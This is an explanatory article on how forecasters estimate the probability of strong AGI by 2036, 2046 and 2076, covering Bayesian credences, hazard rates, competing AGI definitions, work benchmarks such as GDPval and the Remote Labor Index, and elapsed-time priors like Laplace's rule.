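# The Probability of Strong Artificial General Intelligence Within 10, 20 and 50 Years, and How Such Estimates Are Formed

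## What a probability of AGI by a given year says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as chess or translation. Researchers have been trying to build one since the 1950s. Strong AGI is a more demanding version that outperforms very effective practitioners on most economically useful tasks. Expectations about its arrival affect decisions about regulation, investment, safety research and careers. Nobody can name the date with confidence, so forecasters mostly give a probability that it will exist by a given year.

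These probabilities differ enormously. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Most of that gap is disagreement about AI. But the numbers are also not directly comparable, because Lifland's group assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development and the commenter stated no such assumption.

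### Credence, prior and evidence

A 10% probability of AGI by 2036 is a credence, the term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses for the strength of a belief. It is not a frequency, because nobody can repeat the next decade and count how often AGI arrives. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described the estimates in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances".

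That does not make every set of numbers acceptable. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject describes two requirements: credences must obey the laws of probability, and they must change with evidence according to a rule. Someone who gives 30% to AGI by 2046 therefore cannot give 40% to AGI by 2036, because any world with AGI by 2036 also has it by 2046. The credence a person holds before seeing some evidence is the prior, and Bayes' rule turns it into the credence afterwards:

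odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A hypothetical forecaster starts with a 10% probability of AGI by 2036, which is odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster then sees a test result that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

Forecasters can respond differently to the same evidence. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the most bullish member of Lifland's group, gave a 50% chance to a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team working without AI. Then the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted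 for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which had a probability of less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. By November all of them thought the superhuman researcher likely to arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), considered the same report and stayed a little under 50%. He also complained that many people were late to absorb news that the AI companies had been giving out for months. His complaint is fair in Bayesian terms, because evidence a forecaster already expected should change the forecast very little.

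### Cumulative probability and hazard rate

"25% by 2046" is the cumulative probability that AGI arrives in or before 2046. For later dates, this probability can only stay the same or rise. The hazard rate is the probability that AGI arrives during a given period if it has not arrived by the start of that period.

Suppose a forecaster, again invented, gives a 10% probability of AGI within ten years of the end of 2026, 25% within twenty years and 50% within fifty. The hazard in the first decade is 10%. The second decade adds 15 percentage points, but the probability that AGI has not arrived by the start of that decade is only 90%, so the hazard is 15 ÷ 90, or 16.7%. The last thirty years add 25 of the remaining 75 points, which is a third, or about 12.6% per decade if the rate is steady.

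So this forecaster thinks AGI is most likely to arrive in roughly the 2040s, and that the chance per decade falls afterwards. Someone might hold this view if they expect money and computing power to pour into AI until the mid-2040s, and would take failure by then as a sign that the problem is harder than it looked.

The simplest alternative is a constant hazard, which means that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year if it has not arrived already. If that chance is 1%, the probability of getting through ten years without AGI is 0.99 to the power of 10, or 90.4%, so the probability that it arrives is 9.6%. The same calculation gives 18.2% for twenty years and 39.5% for fifty. Adding up the yearly percentages would give 10%, 20% and 50%, which is too high by 0.4 percentage points at ten years and 10.5 at fifty.

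The median date is the point at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. It is the figure people quote most, and it leaves out a great deal:

| Invented forecast | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, then easing hazard | 10% | 25% | 50% | 2076 |
| Constant 1% a year | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 2095 |
| Little chance before mid-century | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2076 |

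The top and bottom rows have the same median, but their probabilities of AGI by 2036 differ by a factor of ten. That difference matters to anyone deciding what to do before then. The top two rows have almost the same probability for 2036, although their medians are nineteen years apart.

*AI Risk timelines* argues that when the stakes are as high as human extinction, plans should be based on the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not the median date. That date is 2036 in the table's top row and about 2049 in the bottom row. Commenters replied, with some justification, that the forecasts behind the post's 10% figure use a weak definition of AGI, but the argument for planning around the 10% date does not depend on that figure.

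Probabilities for two different years are much more informative than a probability for one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, reports that as of February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, on the site's own definition. Together, these figures imply that in each year between those dates, AGI had a nearly 10% chance of arriving if it hadn't already.

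### Mode, median and mean

Distributions over AGI dates usually have a long right tail, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could take centuries. This skew makes the mode, median and mean differ. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the mode (the most likely year) is 2027, since AGI can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived in any earlier one. The median is 2095, and the mean is 2126 because a small chance of a very long wait raises it.

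Confusion between the mode and the median has already caused public misunderstanding of AGI forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario around the year they thought most likely, and later added a note saying that their medians had been somewhat later. When the group published new forecasts, several newspapers reported a large retreat. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles had compared an old mode with newer figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller change than a comparison with 2027 suggests.

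*Broad Timelines*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord at Forethought in March 2026, uses Kokotajlo's forecast to argue against giving single dates. The forecast's most likely year was 2028, but it gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval (the range that leaves out 10% at each end) ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord also split the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. The total, a 76% chance by January 2037, is more useful than the median year alone.

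Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In August 2026, according to a summary by the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ord's median was still 2038 and he still could not rule out arrival within nine months. These views are consistent because a median of 2038 leaves half the probability for earlier dates, and some of it can fall within those nine months.

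### The share that falls on "never"

The cumulative probability of AGI need not reach 100%. AGI might be impossible in practice, civilisation might collapse first, or people might permanently ban it. In the central case, Davidson put an initial weight of 10% on AGI being impossible, and in the most sceptical case, 20%. The central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which left an 80% probability that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never.

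If a forecast assigns any probability to AGI never arriving, its mean arrival date is meaningless because the average includes an infinite wait. The median is still a finite date as long as that probability is below 50%.

The weight on "never" also grows with each year that passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster starts with 10% on "never" and 90% on a hazard of 1% a year. The chance of fifty years without AGI is 100% if AGI is impossible and 60.5% otherwise. After fifty such years, Bayes' rule therefore raises the 10% to 15.5%. The forecaster's overall hazard falls, even though the hazard if AGI is possible stays at 1%. Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of success after a run of failures, also produces a falling hazard, for a related reason.

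### What the forecast assumes

An unconditional forecast accounts for everything that might happen, including wars, a pause in AI development or heavy regulation, while a conditional forecast excludes some of those possibilities. Forecasters do not always say which kind they are giving, and sometimes they have not decided. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this problem in its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Since then its figures have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

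Converting a probability that assumes nobody slows AGI development into an unconditional one requires two more estimates, the chance that somebody does slow it and the chance of AGI by the same year in that case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 without a slowdown, a 20% chance of a slowdown, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 if there is one. The unconditional probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If the chance of a slowdown were 60%, it would be 26%.

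A government considering a pause in AI development needs a forecast that assumes no pause, because one that already allows for the pause would be circular. A pension fund cannot influence that decision, so the unconditional forecast is more useful to it. Mowshowitz points out that AI companies or governments may yet agree to limit the pace of development, which would push all the short forecasts later.

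### Karnofsky's 2016 estimate

Major decisions can depend on one such probability, as an early published example shows. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, was preparing to make AI risk a major priority for its grants. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% probability of transformative AI within the next twenty years. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify by performing, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half its wages.

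Karnofsky gave 10% as a lower bound rather than a best guess. He was "fairly (not highly)" confident that the most thorough investigation possible would give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. The post also says that there was no solid basis for estimating the likelihood.

Karnofsky based his estimate mainly on a long series of conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and only secondarily on surveys and trends. The three had been listing the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. Their combined views suggested a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that they were close friends and an unrepresentative sample, and that undocumented conversations could do little to persuade an outsider. To check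 that 10% was more than an expression of ignorance, he compared it with the chance of competitive meat grown from stem cells within twenty years, which he put at 5% or less.

Open Philanthropy restated its twenty-year forecast from 2016 as "by 2036", and Davidson chose the same year partly so that readers could compare the two results. That year is now also the ten-year horizon. But a forecast for a fixed date covers less time with every year that passes. If the original 10% reflected a constant hazard over twenty years, then after ten years without transformative AI, the probability for the remaining ten would be only 5.1%.

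Karnofsky did not lower the figure as time passed. By 2021, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, his estimate was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, leaving about one third for later or never. If "more than 10%" is taken as exactly 10%, these estimates imply a hazard of about 7% per decade until 2036, 22% per decade from then to 2060, and just under 10% per decade for the rest of the century.

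### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and so on. Most people are overconfident until they practise. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

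The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the average, over many yes-or-no questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. If Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% is scored as exactly 10%, it will score 0.01 if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036 and 0.81 if it has. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 by saying so, 0.098 by saying 1% and 0.25 by saying 50%.

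These tools are weak for AGI because it arrives once or not at all, and a single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster was calibrated. For the fifty-year horizon, that outcome comes in 2076. The Brier score is also poor at separating very small probabilities. If 2035 ends without AGI, forecasters who said 1% and 0.01% will get practically the same score, even though one estimate was a hundred times the other. That leaves forecasters' records on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics, economics and AI benchmarks. 80,000 Hours warns that skill at those may not carry over to something so distant and so unlike anything before it.

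## What counts as strong AGI

Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI can still give different dates for AGI if they define it differently. A stricter definition can make the date later but not earlier. If every system that meets definition A also meets definition B, then A cannot be more likely than B to be met by any given year.

Survey respondents do not always follow this rule. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when somebody could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that can do every task can surely do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the combined forecasts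 reached 50% for FAOL 69 years later than for HLMI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the published definition closest to strong AGI, meaning AI that outperforms very effective practitioners on most economically useful tasks. The definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. It requires a commercially available system to outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee", as measured by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

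A footnote to the same article sets a much higher standard than this definition, describing AGI as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so their median year of 2050 includes any delay in recognising it.

### "Very effective practitioners"

The average person is a poor standard for AGI because employers do not hire people at random. Benjamin Todd makes this point in *Do we already have AGI?* about models that win gold at the mathematics Olympiad. They beat nearly everyone alive, but a company that needs a mathematician will compare them with mathematicians.

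"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, defines five levels by comparing AGI's performance with that of humans. "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled humans, and "Expert" AGI matches the 90th. Above these are "Virtuoso" and then "Superhuman" AGI, which outperforms everyone. A very effective practitioner fits best at the "Expert" level, well short of the best in the world.

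Requiring AI to match the best human workers rather than the median probably delays the date more for some kinds of work than for others. Ordinary and excellent bookkeepers produce much the same accounts, so an AI that matches one will soon match the other. In research, a few people make most of the important discoveries, and AI could take years to get from the level of the median researcher to that of the best.

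The comparison between AI and humans also depends on which tools the humans have. A reader of Todd's article objected that an expert with pencil and paper is far better at mathematics than one without, and better still with mathematical software. An accountant in 2036 will have AI tools, so if AI is compared with that accountant, every improvement in AI also makes the human harder to beat. LEAP avoids this by fixing the human standard at 2025.

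### "Most"

An AI could do most of the tasks in a job without covering most of the working hours or most of the wages. Suppose a lawyer has ten tasks in a week. Eight are short paperwork tasks that take ten hours in total. The other two, negotiating and appearing in court, take thirty hours in total and are billed at twice the hourly rate. An AI that can do only the paperwork covers 80% of the tasks, 25% of the hours and 14% of the fees.

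It also matters whether the threshold applies to the whole economy or to each occupation. Suppose there are 100 occupations with equal numbers of tasks, and an AI does 95% of the tasks in 99 of them and 80% in the last. It does almost 95% of all tasks, clearly "most" of them, but fails LEAP's test because of one occupation. LEAP's date is therefore when the last occupation reaches the threshold, which could be much later than when a typical one does.

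### "Economically useful tasks"

Early definitions of machine intelligence included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that machines went on struggling with objects and that common definitions of AGI narrowed, first to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

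That change brought the date of AGI closer without any progress in AI. Including physical work would delay it by the time needed to develop capable robots and, if the definition requires actual use, to build them in large numbers. An AI confined to a computer might also never meet a definition that requires doing most of the world's work by hours, because about a quarter of the world's workers are in farming and many more build, clean, cook, drive or care for people.

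The list of tasks can also change. When machines take over a task, people move to work that machines do badly. If "most economically useful tasks" means the work people are paid for at the time, the standard becomes harder to meet as AI advances. A fixed list avoids this problem, but if the list is too old, machines can meet the standard without being intelligent. Most work in 1800 was farm work, and tractors arguably do much of it better than very effective farm workers. A list from the mid-2020s is better because it already includes programming, law and research.

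Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that nobody can test whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, because the set of tasks to cover keeps growing. A fixed list of tasks answers most of that objection. They also argue that humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, plays chess better than any other person, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "general", but strong AGI only requires comparing a system with people at their paid work.

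### "Outperforms"

An AI can produce better work than a person and still be a worse choice for an employer, because it may cost more, fail unpredictably or need supervision.

Reliability is the hardest of these to include in a definition. An AI might do better work than a professional nineteen times out of twenty and make a disastrous mistake the twentieth time. Whether it outperforms the professional then depends on how easily the client can spot the mistake. A missing wall in a floor plan is easy to spot, but a wrong load calculation may not be.

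Autonomy also distinguishes a system that can replace a worker from a tool that a worker uses. HLMI must work unaided and OpenAI's AGI must be "highly autonomous", while LEAP's definition has no explicit autonomy requirement. Without one, a model could qualify by doing well on tasks after a person has chosen them, explained them and given it the right files.

Other definitions use economic effects rather than performance. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term, lists $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. Both are easy to measure, but they depend on adoption as well as ability. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a very capable AI could fail to raise growth if regulation or slow-moving businesses kept it from being used. AI Impacts told its respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, which makes the forecast date earlier by however long adoption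 takes.

### The main definitions compared

The table lists the definitions roughly from easiest to hardest to meet. TED-AI, short for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is the AI Futures Project's term. The 2025 entry comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI on ten cognitive abilities taken from human intelligence testing, each worth 10% of the total score.

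| Definition | What the AI must do | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, "Emerging" | Equal or somewhat exceed an unskilled human at a wide range of tasks | No | None |
| DeepMind, "Competent" | Match the median skilled human at a wide range of tasks | No | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | No | None |
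| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not stated | None |
| Strong AGI | Outperform very effective practitioners on most economically useful tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
| LEAP | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times human cost |
| TED-AI | "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | No | None |
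| Davidson | Do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human | No | Human cost |
| FAOL | Do any occupation better than human workers | Yes | Below human cost |
| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes | Below human cost |

The order of HLMI and TED-AI, near the bottom, is debatable. HLMI includes physical work such as plumbing but compares machines with ordinary workers, while TED-AI leaves out physical work but compares them with the best experts. Someone who expects robotics to be easy and top-level research to be hard would swap the two.

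A forecast for one row can at best set a bound on the forecast for another. Anyone who gives TED-AI a 30% chance by 2036 should give DeepMind's "Competent" level at least 30% by then. They could give LEAP's AGI less than 30%, because a TED-AI that cost ten times as much as a human expert would exceed LEAP's cost limit.

### GDPval

Since no one can test an AI on every task in the economy, researchers use samples of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. In one task, the model takes the role of a touring band's audio technician and must draw a one-page stage plan showing every amplifier, microphone and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

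Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. The main score is the share of tasks the AI wins or ties, so about 50% suggests parity with an experienced professional. Claude Opus 4.1 scored nearly 50% when OpenAI introduced the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. The best model in OpenAI's updated results scored roughly 74%.

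The latest rankings come from a version run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which gives models web access and a command line. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, against 1857 for Meta's Muse Wonder Full and 1856 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Elo ratings come from head-to-head results, as in chess, and each of these has a margin of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. One DeepSeek model is set at 1600, and by the usual Elo formula Opus 5.5 should beat it about 82% of the time. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how they compare with the 90th-percentile professional.

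GDPval also leaves out much of what a job involves. The model gets a complete brief and one attempt, with no colleague to consult and no client who changes their mind. OpenAI found that models were about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but it counted only the time and price of running the models, not the human work of checking and using the results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models to become more useful as their scores on such tests rise, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

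### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, uses longer and messier work. It contains 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who supplied the original brief, the files, the finished work, the hours worked and the price. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

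Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Later that year, Scale Labs listed Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model.

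This rise gives a rough idea of how much the meaning of "most" matters. Measured as odds, the best score grew about 27-fold in roughly a year. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would pass 50% in about six weeks and 90% in about nine months, so requiring 90% instead of 50% would add around eight months. The real gap is probably longer. Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the past doubling time of a score with a ceiling may not continue. Part of the rise also came from better test conditions. The budget per project began at $30 and later rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the testers added a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission.

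The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, anything that requires talking to the client, and projects whose success takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Design, video and 3D modelling feature heavily, so a model could score badly and still do excellent legal work. The human level is below 100%, since a second freelancer with the same brief would presumably not match the first every time. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, labels its *Remote Labor Index* page "Not enough info".

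Human judges make the test expensive, but replacing them has not worked well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. This judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the model itself was crude and malformed.

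Both tests compare AI with an experienced professional, not with the 90th percentile, so passing either would be weaker evidence of strong AGI than it might seem, even for the kinds of work they cover. A small test at Epoch AI came closer to a real workplace. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphics and short research articles, to find out whether they could automate the organisation. The verdict in October was that they could not yet do so.

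### Three hard cases

An AI could prove famous theorems and still be unable to keep a job for a month, and real systems have been close to this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that it put the known proof into a form a computer can check. The model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Earlier that year, Todd judged that AI was worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

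Such an AI fails the definition of strong AGI, since mathematics and physics are a small part of the economy. A harder case is an AI that does 90% of the tasks in every office job but cannot remember what a client wanted three weeks ago. It could satisfy LEAP's wording if that memory falls in the remaining 10%, even though no one could leave it in charge of a job. METR's definition avoids this problem by including complex, months-long projects. The definition of strong AGI should include them too, because seeing a project through is one of the most useful things a practitioner does.

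An AI that does all desk work but no plumbing satisfies every definition in the table that excludes physical work, provided that it is good and cheap enough, but it fails FAOL and HLMI. Whether it is strong AGI depends on whether physical tasks are required, which the term leaves unstated. LEAP's exclusion of physical work is sensible for most purposes, because AI that could do all research and management would change the world even if people still did the plumbing. Someone forecasting the end of human employment needs HLMI or FAOL instead.

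The delay between the two milestones could be short if AI that can do desk work speeds up robotics research, a possibility METR raises. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test of handling objects with two robot arms, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But the arms and objects are simulated, and a real plumber works in cramped spaces on undocumented pipes.

The last case is an AI that does better work than humans but costs more. If it does $100 of human work for $300, it meets LEAP's cost limit but fails those of Davidson, FAOL and HLMI. TED-AI has no cost limit, so even a price of $10,000 would not rule the AI out. The best models tend to be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks the model first of 74 for intelligence and lists it as the most expensive of 73, at $26.54 per task.

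Failures also add to the cost. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every RLI project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950. The average project paid a freelancer $633, so the AI would cost more than the human, but well under five times as much. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, each accepted project would cost about $360. Neither figure includes the cost of checking which projects failed. A cost limit might therefore delay AGI only briefly if success rates keep rising and checking is cheap.

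### The claim that AGI already exists

In *Nature* in February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that current frontier models should already count as AGI. The argument is serious, although Goldfeder and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the confusion the term has caused. No human is an expert in everything, and people who cannot speak Mandarin or repair a car still count as generally intelligent. Leading models can write, program, translate and answer questions across more subjects than any one person knows. On this view, a model can be generally intelligent without a body and despite mistakes and odd gaps in its abilities, which humans have too.

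The argument holds for definitions that emphasize breadth and require only modest skill. ChatGPT already counted as "Emerging" AGI in DeepMind's 2023 paper. Whether models have reached the "Competent" level is more debatable. Todd points out that DeepMind's researchers still did not think so in their 2025 update. He also lists easy tasks that models could not do, such as finishing a children's Pokémon game. Some of this evidence quickly became outdated. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models were winning over 90% of games of *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy game, on its basic setting.

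On the 2025 definition, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A model with full marks in everything else would still score only 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test so that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another, which is their main disagreement with people who think AGI has arrived.

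The claim is false under OpenAI's definition and all the stricter ones. Even the best model completes fewer than half of the RLI's projects to a professional standard, and those projects don't involve clients, colleagues or physical work. Some people reply that the models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. Todd answers that the models themselves lack some of the skills, and that the complete system does not exist until somebody builds the software.

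Someone who accepts Chen's definition should put the probability of AGI by 2036, 2046 and 2076 at 100%. That follows from the definition, but an employer or a government would still want to know when AI will outperform a very good accountant over a whole year.

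## Priors that use only the time elapsed

An elapsed-time prior is a probability of AGI based only on the fact that researchers have been trying to build it since 1956 and have not succeeded. The best-known method, Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, gives about a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, 22% by 2046 and 41% by 2076, after 70 years of failure.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) takes recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and puts the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one.

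The method treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance, p, that the sun fails to rise. It starts by assuming that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (a uniform prior). For AGI, each trial is a year of research, and p is the chance that the year produces AGI.

If someone knew p, the chance of N failures in a row would be (1 − p) to the power of N. Averaging that over every value of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/(N + 1). In the same way, the chance of N + 1 failures in a row is 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next trial also fails, (N + 1)/(N + 2), so:

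chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + 2)

The same division for k further trials gives:

chance of success within k further trials = k/(N + k + 1)

This result also follows without averaging. Suppose p is a random number between 0 and 1, each trial gets its own random number from the same range, and a trial succeeds if its number is below p. After N failures, p is the lowest of N + 1 numbers. Another k trials bring the total to N + k + 1 numbers, each equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that one of the new trials has the lowest number, and so that at least one succeeds, is k/(N + k + 1).

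The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 is the usual starting point for AI research. Counting from the end of that year to the end of 2026 gives 70 failures, one per year. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1/72, or 1.4%. The chances for ten, twenty and fifty years are 10/81, 20/91 and 50/121, or 12.3%, 22.0% and 41.3%. The median date is 2097.

A constant annual hazard of 1/72 would give a 50.3% chance of AGI within fifty years. Laplace's rule gives a lower chance because it treats each further year without AGI as evidence that p is small. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2076, the rule will give a 0.8% chance for the following year.

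In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson did the same calculation with 64 failures, up to the end of 2020, and got a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. That probability has since fallen to 12%, mostly because ten years now remain instead of sixteen.

### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived almost the same formula in a different way. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed only that he was a random intelligent observer, and derived a 95% range of 0.2 million to 8 million years for the total lifespan of the human species. The reasoning works for anything with a beginning and an end. If someone observes it at a moment that isn't special, the share of its lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

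AI research has gone 70 years without producing AGI. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the period before AGI, there is a 12.5% chance that more than 70/80, or 87.5%, of the period is over and AGI will arrive within ten years. More generally, after N years without AGI, the chance of AGI within the next k years is k/(N + k), which gives 22.2% for twenty years and 41.7% for fifty. Gott's 95% range for the time remaining runs from 1/39 of the time elapsed to 39 times as long, so AGI should arrive between late 2028 and 4756.

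*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that the method's 95% range was right for 295 of the 312 world leaders in power on the day the original paper came out (94.55%), but very wide ranges are easy to satisfy. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the formula gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional rules narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton stayed in office for another 2,795 days.

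Gott accepts that better data give better forecasts. He would not use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves found "a grain of truth" in the method but rejected Gott's claim that it works universally.

For AGI, the doubtful step is treating the observer as random. Far more people ask about AGI now than in 1970. If the number asking doubles every five years until AGI arrives, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so in the five years before it arrives, so a random one of them should give AGI a 50% chance within five years. Assuming instead that 2026 is a random year gives 6.7% for the same period. The usual figures rest on the second assumption, but the argument gives no strong reason to prefer it.

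### The Pareto prior

The formula k/(N + k) also follows from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, in which the chance of waiting at least t years is proportional to 1/t. However long the wait has been, there is a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again. People often call this the Lindy effect. The distribution has such a long tail that the mean wait is infinite.

Laplace's rule gives nearly the same figures because its chance of waiting at least t years is 1/(t + 1). If the trials are months or days instead of years, t is larger and the extra 1 matters less. With infinitely short trials, the rule becomes the Pareto distribution. Laplace, Gott and Pareto are therefore close to being one calculation, so their agreement should not make anyone more confident in the 12%.

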